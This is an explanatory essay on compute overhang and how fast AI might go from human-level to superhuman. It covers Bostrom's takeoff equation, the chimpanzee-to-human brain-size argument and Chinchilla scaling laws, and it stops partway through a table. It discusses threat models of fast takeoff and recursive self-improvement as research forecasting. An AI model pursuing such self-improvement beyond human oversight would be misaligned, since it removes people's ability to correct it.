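# Compute overhang and the cost of going from human-level to superhuman AI

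## The argument and the terms it uses

Compute overhang, also known by the older name hardware overhang, is a state in which far more computing hardware is available than the first capable artificial intelligence (AI) needs, so that much more AI can follow at once. Forecasters use the idea to debate the transition period, often called takeoff, between the first broadly useful AI and AI that is clearly better than the best people at most cognitive tasks. Some expect this period to be very short because the chips used to build the first broadly useful AI could also run many copies of it or train a stronger successor. Others think the next step needs more computing power than any plausible stock of spare chips could provide.

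The idea is older than large language models. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave an early statement of it in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), and Nick Bostrom made it part of a general account of takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gives the shortest version. In this scenario, computing power keeps growing by Moore's law, with a dollar buying twice as much every eighteen months or so, while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. Every five years of delay makes the hardware about ten times cheaper. When somebody finally writes the software, cheap machines are already available to run it, and the AI population grows by copying and soon passes the human one. A longer delay in writing the software therefore makes its arrival more abrupt.

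### The argument step by step

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Broadly useful AI first appears close to a critical size, a scale of model or training run at which a small further increase brings a large gain in ability.
2. At that moment far more hardware is available than the new system needs.
3. The next step up costs little compared with that hardware.
4. So only a short time separates the first useful AI from a great many capable systems, or from a superhuman one.

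The "or" in the last line joins two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The claim about many copies depends only on premise 2. It requires a finished model that takes little compute to run and plenty of machines to run it on, and it would hold even if no critical size existed. The claim about a smarter system depends on all three premises, because somebody has to build the successor, and a bigger model that was only slightly better would be of little use.

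Bostrom makes nearly the same distinction. He expects it to be easy to run more instances of a program by adding computers, and to make each instance think faster by using faster computers. He considers it less straightforward to make the program think *better* by adding computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond human level, likewise treats bigger models and bigger groups of instances as separate pathways. It leaves open which of the two gets more out of a given amount of compute.

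One argument for expecting a critical size comes from Bostrom's book, which describes an AI that combines specialised problem-solving techniques with a general reasoner. As long as the general reasoner gives worse answers than the specialised techniques, improving it does not improve the system's overall performance. Once it overtakes them, the whole system starts to improve as fast as the reasoner does, with no increase in effort. A comment under *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, makes the fair reply that the example explains how observers could mistake easy progress for hard progress, but not why progress would become easier. Anyone who had measured the general reasoner directly would have seen no jump.

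### Compute and how people count it

Compute means the amount of calculation done, or the chips that do it. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the calculation a developer does once to produce a model. Running compute, which engineers call inference, is the calculation needed each time someone uses the finished model.

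Training a model takes far more compute than running it, and the claim about copies depends on that gap. One rough estimate is that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in September 2023, took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run. The estimate comes from a reader's comment on *Cruxes for overhang*, a post published that month by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. If those guesses are right, the training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies on the day training ended. The commenter also says the gap widens with scale, since a model three times larger takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

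Researchers measure compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of one hundred. The habit comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. As compute grows, the error falls smoothly but ever more slowly, so each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying compute again rather than adding a fixed amount.

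An algorithm that needs a third of the calculation to reach the same result has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending on hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. They round the result, 11.25, down to ten and warn that the true rate could be much higher or lower. At tenfold a year, effective compute grows a hundredfold in two years. The raw training compute of the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

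Needing a large increase in compute does not necessarily mean a long wait. Ordinary growth provides two orders of magnitude in a few years, and an overhang matters because it would let a developer use that much more compute immediately.

### What "overhang" has come to mean

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which, by the time someone develops the software for powerful AI, enough hardware to run many such systems already exists. In that situation, as soon as there is one powerful system, there are probably many. If the software is developed while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI is expensive too and stays rare for a while.

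Few writers have kept to that definition. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short forum post, reports that its author asked friends what the phrase meant and got different answers. The most common was that hardware sufficient for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this definition is useless because arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so the statement means nothing until someone specifies the methods. At least four meanings are in use, and they concern different quantities.

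The AI Impacts definition of overhang compares the world's hardware with the compute needed to run one finished model. A surplus means that the hardware could run multiple copies of the model.

*Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends another meaning, that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts used the word in a similar way in *Cruxes for overhang*, which measures overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. This kind of surplus yields a bigger model if the extra compute is not wasted. The post doubts that it would all be put to good use, arguing that a lab would do better at a 10^28 FLOP run if it had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year before.

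These two surpluses can have very different sizes in the same laboratory. Suppose a developer uses every chip it can obtain to train a human-level AI. It has no spare chips for a larger training run, but if the figures are like those for GPT-4, it has enough to run more than a thousand copies of the AI it just trained. A forecaster who says only that there is "no overhang" could therefore be right that the developer can't yet train a larger successor, but badly underestimate how many copies it can run.

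The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example comes from a 2010 report by advisers to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. The example shows that inefficiency on that scale can go unnoticed for years in a well-studied problem, but it doesn't show whether training and running AI models are comparably inefficient.

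The last meaning of overhang appears in arguments about policy. If a government stops AI developers from training larger models while chips keep improving, more hardware becomes available than developers are allowed to use. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the general case as a pause in a technology whose inputs keep getting better. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by AI Impacts, a burst of progress would follow only if the restriction ended suddenly (or developers got round it) and developers could then catch up to where they would have been, instead of resuming at the old pace. The post suggests they would catch up partly but not fully, because much of what drives AI forward, such as revenue, practical experience and help from earlier models, would not have accumulated during the pause.

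The word "available" needs some care in each of these senses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Most of the rest has owners with their own uses for it, and a developer who wanted it quickly would have to outbid them.

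### Bostrom's equation

To connect all this with the speed of takeoff, Bostrom proposes a simple relation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into making a system smarter, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Intelligence rises quickly when the effort is large, the resistance is low, or both. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and gives political institutions time to adapt. A moderate one lasts months or years and lets people respond with the tools they already have. In a fast one, which takes minutes, hours or days, people can rely only on preparations made beforehand. He thinks a slow takeoff is improbable.

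Overhang is a reason to expect low recalcitrance, the denominator in Bostrom's equation. Once a system has human-level software, the easiest way to get more out of it is to buy more machines, and in the short run twice the money buys twice the machines. The room for growth depends on how much hardware the project already uses. Bostrom estimates that a system running on a single personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, whereas a program that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to scale. Custom chips might add one or two orders of magnitude. Later, demand from the AI systems themselves would push up the price of hardware. He also considers a content overhang, a stock of human writing that a system could absorb within weeks of learning to read well, and an algorithm overhang of ready-made improvements, which he thinks is less likely.

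The case for a content overhang has weakened. Developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could be called human-level, and Genewein and colleagues now describe internet-scale data as close to exhausted. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* had predicted this, asking why a machine that reads very fast would not have read nearly everything before reaching human level. The commenter also argued that if hardware is cheap and useful, a project should already be using plenty of it before that point.

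The equation makes it easy to miss the difference between an overhang and a feedback loop. An overhang is a fixed surplus of compute, so a surplus of a factor of 1,000 is used up after a thousandfold increase. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the system that does the improving, has no such built-in limit, and it raises the equation's numerator by adding to the design effort. Either could happen without the other, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom accordingly list them as separate causes of a sudden transition.

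Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that none of the three quantities in the equation has a unit, and then shows how much turns on the denominator. Write *I* for intelligence. Let outsiders contribute a constant effort *b* and let the system contribute effort in proportion to its own intelligence, *aI*. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / *k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. Now let recalcitrance rise with intelligence as well, as *cI* + *d*, because the easy improvements go first. As *I* becomes large, the rate of growth settles at *a*/*c*, a constant. Intelligence still rises, but at a steady pace, and there is no explosion.

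Bostrom's book discusses rising recalcitrance, contrary to Benthall's claim that he overlooks it. The book holds that a fast takeoff could survive a moderate rise if the design effort grew quickly enough. But in this model, growth keeps accelerating only if recalcitrance rises more slowly than intelligence does, which is a tight limit on what can count as "moderate". The equation doesn't determine whether recalcitrance will stay within that limit, so settling the dispute requires measuring how much improvement additional compute and effort produce.

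### Where the transition starts and ends

How long the transition lasts also depends on how a forecaster defines its start and end. Bostrom defines the start as the point when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids of 2014. He defines the end as "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large collectives of human experts in virtually every domain. To illustrate ASI, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. ASI would reliably beat them, perhaps in a year or less. A system that equals human experts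 in every domain without surpassing them falls between the two definitions.

Anyone who counts the transition as over once AI beats the best individual people will report a shorter one than Genewein and colleagues would from the same events. The choice of endpoint also affects which half of the argument matters. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a large enough group of well-organised copies might qualify even if no single copy is a genius. If superhuman AI must be a better individual mind, copies can at most help to build it.

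It is also unclear when AI counts as human-level, because machine abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. In one of their examples, AI can now translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, which is far beyond the median person, even if the same systems still make mistakes elsewhere. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* attributes some of the confusion to this unclear starting point. Bostrom's takeoff begins at human level, whereas the AI researcher Paul Christiano counts the acceleration that weaker systems cause before then. The commenter suggests separate terms for overhang before and after AGI.

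### Five views

There are five main positions in the disagreement about compute overhang. Some people think that making a human-level system two or three times larger would be enough, because useful AI will first appear so close to a critical size that a slightly larger system would be far more able, much as humans outstrip chimpanzees with a brain only a few times larger. Others infer from the scaling laws that each clear gain takes about a hundred times more training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an analyst's judgement that a step of that size every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which is unrealistic. A third group thinks it hardly matters how much compute a smarter successor would need, since a vast number of fast, cooperating copies of a human-level system would be transformative on their own. Forethought's *Will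 AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI which automates AI research could improve algorithms fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, so that better software would make up for the missing compute. Finally, some people doubt that there will be any spare hardware, because developers will already be using every chip they can get well before AI reaches human level.

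## The view that a factor of two or three is enough

The idea that a mind could have a critical size goes back at least to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which compares a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds resembled the small pile, since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few people respond with a whole theory, in which each idea leads to others. Animal minds seemed to him "very definitely subcritical", and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

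A small change could matter a great deal when ideas lead to further ideas. Suppose each idea leads on average to *k* more. The eventual total, including the first idea, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below one. Raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.99, an increase of 10 per cent, therefore raises the total from 10 to 100. Raising *k* by about another 1 per cent, to one, makes the total unlimited.

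*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the real figures for Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile in Chicago, the first to go critical. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, *k* was 0.9946. If they alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

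Neither writer offers the pile as evidence about minds. Turing called this part of his paper "recitations tending to produce belief", and Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy. Turing's version also fits poorly with the view that brain size is the critical quantity, because it separates some humans from others, and human brains are all roughly the same size. He thought programming was the main obstacle to a thinking machine, and that the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already.

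### From chimpanzees to humans

The case for a critical size rests mostly on evolution. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advises the funder Open Philanthropy, put it at more than three times in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shulman also argues that the two brains have much the same design, relying on the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts each species' neurons by dissolving brains and counting the cell nuclei. Across a wide range of mammals, the number of neurons and the sizes of the brain's regions change in characteristic ways as brains get bigger, and she describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

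The difference in achievement, however, is enormous. Humans have been to the Moon, and no other ape has done anything comparable. If a similar brain three times as large makes that much difference, achievement can't be rising in proportion to size, and a modest increase at some point must have brought a very large gain. By the same argument, a developer with a system near human level might make it two or three times larger and get a gain comparable to the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

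Yudkowsky also points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In terms of Bostrom's equation, this suggests that recalcitrance did not rise steeply as hominids became more intelligent. Yudkowsky admits that the comparison is extremely simplified, but thinks a more careful analysis reaches about the same conclusion.

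A more recent version appears in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the page, intelligence is probably subject to threshold effects, meaning that outcomes change greatly once ability passes a certain level. Such effects can occur even when ability rises gradually. The supplement describes the transition from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence as gradual but quick by evolutionary standards, and industrialisation as quicker still, with both too fast for other animals to adapt.

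The supplement's example for AI is a system that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power to run. Such a system might be clever enough to discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter-than-human AIs to think thousands of times faster than people. On this view, there is plenty of room for improvement because a human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, while a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city.

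These examples support thresholds in general better than they support a threshold in size. Human brains did not triple in size during the industrial revolution, so a society can evidently pass a threshold without larger brains. In the AI example, the system becomes good enough at research to matter, and the gains that follow come from better software and chips. Reaching that point might take a larger training run, but the supplement doesn't estimate how much larger.

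### How much of the gap comes from size

Yudkowsky doubts that brain size explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which he considers "almost certainly algorithmic". He argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner, because organs can change size quickly when selection favours it. Shulman disagrees, and thinks a bigger brain and a longer childhood can explain much of what makes humans different.

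Yudkowsky uses the fossil record to set an upper limit on the hardware that the step required. The human brain did not have to become a hundred times larger, even to accommodate about five million years of better algorithms. He uses this to argue against theories in which steady gains in intelligence require exponential increases in hardware. The limit is useful, but it applies to extra brain tissue and better algorithms together. The equivalent for AI would be three or four times the hardware plus a great deal of new software, and a developer who supplied only the hardware would have no reason to expect the same result.

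Yudkowsky thinks that brain size and better algorithms reinforced each other. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19 per cent. If additional thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in its immune system. Hominid brains grew, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Extra hardware can also make better algorithms more valuable. Yudkowsky compares this to a company that pays $1 million for an innovation that improves all its processes by 1 per cent. That would be a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million and a great one for a company worth $1 billion.

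Because of this mutual reinforcement, adding hardware could push a system past a critical point, as adding uranium bricks does to a nuclear pile. Yudkowsky considers this possible but sees very little way to estimate the probability. He says he knows relatively little about investment in size, and he doubts that anyone can calculate a fixed threshold, because the return on hardware changes whenever the algorithms improve.

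AI Impacts raises an objection in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that also applies here: if hardware is cheap and useful, a project should already be using plenty of it. The page allows one exception, when the opportunity appears suddenly because somebody has found a much better algorithm. This is close to what Yudkowsky has in mind, but the surprise then comes from the new algorithm.

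### Why evolution stopped where it did

Shulman told Patel that evolution didn't keep enlarging brains because bigger brains also had large drawbacks, and that the benefits and drawbacks seem to have been fairly closely balanced even in recent history. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2 per cent of a person's weight but burns 20 per cent of the calories the body uses at rest, and 65 per cent in newborns. For most of history, disease killed a very large proportion of people, especially during famines. Someone who needed less food, or could put more energy into fighting infection, had a direct advantage over someone slightly cleverer.

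Learning also takes time, and many animals don't live long enough for it to be worthwhile. Shulman's example is a small mammal or lizard with a 50 per cent chance of dying every few months. If we take "a few months" to be three, extending its childhood from three months to thirty means surviving ten of these periods instead of one. Only about one animal in 1,000 would live to use what it had learned. The chance of surviving childhood falls exponentially as childhood gets longer.

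Mutations impose another limit. Each generation acquires new harmful ones, and natural selection removes them faster the more they reduce survival and reproduction. If resistance to malaria saves more lives than slightly better planning on a hunt, selection will first remove the mutations that weaken resistance, leaving more of those that impair the brain.

Patel added that childbirth also limits brain size, because without a caesarean section, doubling the size of a baby's brain would kill the mother, the baby or both. Yudkowsky accepts that this could explain why people with triple-sized heads never appeared. He is less sure that human heads are already as large as birth allows, since some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than modern humans.

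Shulman told Patel that our ancestors could evolve bigger brains because language and technology made learning unusually useful. Other primates also discover useful techniques. Some extract termites with sticks, and capuchin monkeys smash clams with rocks, but they don't actively teach each other and a group easily loses what it has found. Small human populations have lost techniques too. People in Tasmania, cut off from everyone else, lost some of their fishing techniques. Hominids eventually began to accumulate techniques faster than they lost them, which supported larger populations and made intelligence more valuable, and their brains tripled in size.

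A developer training an AI system doesn't face these problems. Predators can't kill the system before its training is finished, and ten times as much training costs roughly ten times as much. Machines could also learn for much longer. Shulman says that compute-optimal training, which divides a training budget between model size and data to minimize error, would require many millions of years of education for a brain of human size. He considers animals systematically under-trained compared with how developers would train an AI system.

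Shulman's account gives a good reason not to treat human intelligence as an upper limit for machines, but it is much weaker evidence of a threshold just above us. Brains would have stopped growing once the disadvantages of further growth matched the benefits, whether the returns to size were rising, steady or falling. He estimates those returns to be modest, with a doubling of the human brain adding about two standard deviations of cognitive ability, enough to take an average person into the top 2 or 3 per cent. *The Physical Limits to Genius* quotes a researcher, Balasubramanian, who thinks diminishing returns from adding brain cells are very likely. Communication already accounts for four fifths of the energy that the human cortex uses, and connecting neurons seems to become harder as brains grow.

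### What evolution was selecting for

AI Impacts objects to the comparison with chimpanzees on more basic grounds, arguing that natural selection favoured the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, not the things humans are now good at. By that standard, it is unclear whether humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids. AI Impacts suggests that if selection had favoured science and engineering all along, an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain might have been like a human, only somewhat worse. Engineering ability would then have developed gradually instead of appearing suddenly.

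Christiano made a similar argument in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. He argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they were not selected to be useful. Developers do aim for usefulness, so he expects AI's usefulness to improve much more steadily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post that examines the essay, calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument. Christiano also points out that selection favoured different traits at different times during evolution.

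Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless because they are not general. Building the first nuclear plant required physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which our ancestors never needed, yet brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people could do all three. Humans differ from chimpanzees by a fairly small number of genes, so he concluded that some small change in a mind's design can make it capable in many fields at once. In his view, this is true of minds regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

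A commenter on another forum post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, grants that such simple changes probably existed, but asks whether people building AI would fail to find them. This seems to be the crux. If developers look for powerful, simple changes and adopt each one as soon as they find it, weak systems will benefit first and no large gain will be left to find near human level. If the crucial change is hard to find, AI could improve for years without it and then improve very quickly once it is found.

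In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the game-playing system MuZero and the language model GPT-3 had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". They handled a wide variety of games or text problems better than a chimpanzee could, but were not as deeply general as a chimpanzee. The uneven abilities that Genewein and colleagues describe suggest that this pattern has continued at a much higher level. AI systems have gained useful skills separately, often well before the rest of a human's abilities. This fits Christiano's account better than it fits the idea of a single leap into generality.

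A later leap is still possible. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes predicts one from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and he cites the human brain as proof that it can exist. He expects the resulting AI to be far more powerful and to need much less compute. If he is right, the transition could be very short, but it would come from that discovery rather than from making existing models larger.

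### Language and accumulated culture

Another explanation for human success is that people learn from each other. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points to symbolic language and cumulative culture, and calls the gap in competence between humans and chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". The ability to build on ancestors' knowledge is all or nothing, so once a species has it, a bigger brain can't bring the same gain again.

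Yudkowsky treats this objection as a problem of dividing credit among causes. Humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees don't, and the more of that difference we attribute to large populations or writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. But the causes depend on each other. Even if a device could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra.

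He also considers whether humans are only just past the communication threshold. People can't transfer complete skills to each other or make thousands of copies of Einstein, and AI systems might do both. But the first small amount of communication could still have been worth more than all the rest. In one of his examples, a thousand individuals who pass on 1 per cent of their knowledge outperform a hundred million who pass on nothing, but a thousand who pass on everything might not outperform a hundred million who pass on 1 per cent. Yudkowsky notes, however, that the printing press seems to have led to greater gains than writing or speech did, which is odd if the main benefit came at the first step.

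*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the human jump to culture, which gave people access to a previously untapped resource. Before culture, most of what an individual learned was lost when it died. The post estimates that preserving this knowledge increased usable resources by a factor of around a billion. It also says that our ancestors' abilities increased smoothly as their brains grew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a critical brain size.

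The post identifies no comparable reserve in AI development. Developers train each new model from scratch, so they lose some earlier work, but each leading model uses several times more compute than the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much compute as the newest one, so even reusing their training perfectly would save little. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they already have much of the benefit that culture gave humans. These points make a repeat of the human jump less likely, but they leave open what a large group of AI copies could do by sharing skills.

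### Whether another threshold lies just above human level

Even if a critical size did separate chimpanzees from humans, it wouldn't follow that there is another one a factor of two or three above us. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously and considers a version of it from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which any mind at human level can think about anything thinkable. He finds this hard to believe, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. Given unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate a mathematician's brain by hand but still wouldn't understand the subject.

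His broader answer is that humans are a young species and probably haven't passed every important threshold. He accepts that we may have crossed some, but doubts that we are 99 per cent of the way through them all rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent. Humans can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error, and any of these abilities might bring another large gain.

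That is a reasonable case for expecting more thresholds somewhere, but it gives no reason to expect one at two or three times human scale. Yudkowsky's examples also have little to do with size. Even a small computer program can already move to new hardware, for instance.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, objects that the comparison is only one case and asks about other pairs of animals that differ in intelligence. Brain size is an unreliable guide to intelligence across distantly related species. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a honeybee can navigate mazes and landscapes as well as a mammal can, with a brain that weighs about a milligram. Herculano-Houzel's work, as the magazine Sapiens describes it, helps explain why some large brains bring greater intelligence and others bring no benefit. She traces part of the difference to a small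 change in brain organisation more than 60 million years ago, soon after primates split from the ancestors of rodents.

Size is still relevant. Schoenemann (2010) argues in *The Meaning of Brain Size* that absolute brain size affects behaviour, but describes the interpretation of brain growth in human evolution as a major unresolved question. The animal evidence suggests that the value of extra size depends on the design, and we can't use it to predict where the next large gain would come for a neural network.

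Some people look for a threshold within the human species instead. Katja Grace (2015) describes their argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* and calls it superficially plausible. The argument is that all human brains have basically the same design, so the range from the least to the most intelligent person must be a narrow part of the space of possible minds, and AI should cross it almost at once. Grace later wrote in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that the version based on brain size does not work in a straightforward way. The range may also be wide when measured in compute, since *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* puts it at close to two orders of magnitude of effective training compute.

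*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a LessWrong post, makes the related case that small differences in ability matter most near the top of the range. Einstein achieved far more than other excellent physicists, yet his brain did not need three times as much training. One commenter suggests that evolution never optimised people for abstract physics, so a lucky variation could make a big difference. AI developers already optimise for abstract reasoning and may have no such easy gain left. Another commenter points out that whoever is slightly ahead makes the discoveries first, so a physicist's fame can exaggerate a small lead in ability.

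### Where the figure comes from

Neither *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* nor the supplement to the 2025 book estimates that two or three times the training compute would take AI from human level to superhuman. Yudkowsky's example of a promising design going critical through hardware alone is a group that runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He also says that a 25 per cent larger brain does not automatically produce superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

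*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* says it is "not obvious" that doubling the training compute of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, would take it from the level of a great physics professor to that of Einstein. Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* connects the chimpanzee comparison to a figure more directly, though it rejects the comparison. If evolution had been selecting largely for technological aptitude, Christiano writes, the comparison would suggest that tripling compute and adding a little fine-tuning could radically increase an AI system's power.

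So the factor of two or three is an inference from brain size. It is probably also too low, because training compute depends on how long a brain learns as well as on its size, and humans have a longer childhood than chimpanzees.

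## The view that the step costs about a hundredfold

Brain size corresponds to only part of what a developer pays for. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The model learns from tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. The cost of training depends on both:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

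Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind studied how best to divide a compute budget between model size and data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the training tokens. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training compute was 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used for Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed less compute to run because it was smaller.

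### Converting size into compute

If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. A model three times larger needs nine times the compute, and a model ten times larger needs a hundred times. Two to three times the compute is enough for a model only about 1.4 to 1.7 times larger.

People who say "three times" and people who say "a hundred times" may be counting different things, since the first figure is the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size and the second is a ratio of compute budgets. If a network three times larger also gets three times as much data to learn from, the chimpanzee comparison implies nine times the compute. By the same rule, a hundredfold increase in compute allows a model ten times larger, which is slightly more than two triplings. The two estimates therefore still differ by a factor of about ten, rather than the factor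 of about thirty that the original figures suggest.

The conversion would have looked different before 2022. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. On those figures, tripling the model's size takes about 4.4 times the compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 22 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how Kaplan's team ran its experiments. The team planned every run for the same number of tokens and judged shorter training from runs that were only partway through, which made shorter training look worse than it is.

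Later work supports increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Chinchilla's guidance holds up under a range of changes to the original analysis. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern in models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word, though these do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's rule recommends and a correspondingly smaller network. The best number of tokens per parameter varies, but the assumption that compute grows with the square of model size seems fairly safe.

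### How fast the error falls

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The other two terms are the extra error from having a finite model and finite data.

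The published constants were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of dots on a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before reaching the best answer. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The 2022 paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. Its range for another figure, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow, which suggested an error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team probably had fewer than 500.

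| Fit | *E* | *A* | *B* | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the DeepMind team used for Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70.

Both rows describe fairly small models trained on one company's text, and there is no reason to expect the same constants for a model built in 2026. The fitting method is still widely used, so *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how uncertain such fits are, concentrates on it. The study describes the conventional search ranges for the constants as "entirely heuristic".

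To find how quickly the error falls when a developer always divides the budget well, hold compute fixed and shift a little of it from data to size. At the best division the shift gains exactly as much as it loses, which requires

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

The two penalties therefore keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows. Compute *C* is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the best *N* grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)), and both penalties shrink at the same rate:

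*L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

The original constants give a γ of about 0.15 and the corrected ones about 0.18. The table shows how these values affect the error above the floor. Its second column assumes that size and data grow equally.

| Training compute | Model size | Fall in error above the floor, original fit | Fall in error above the floor, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 10% | 12% |
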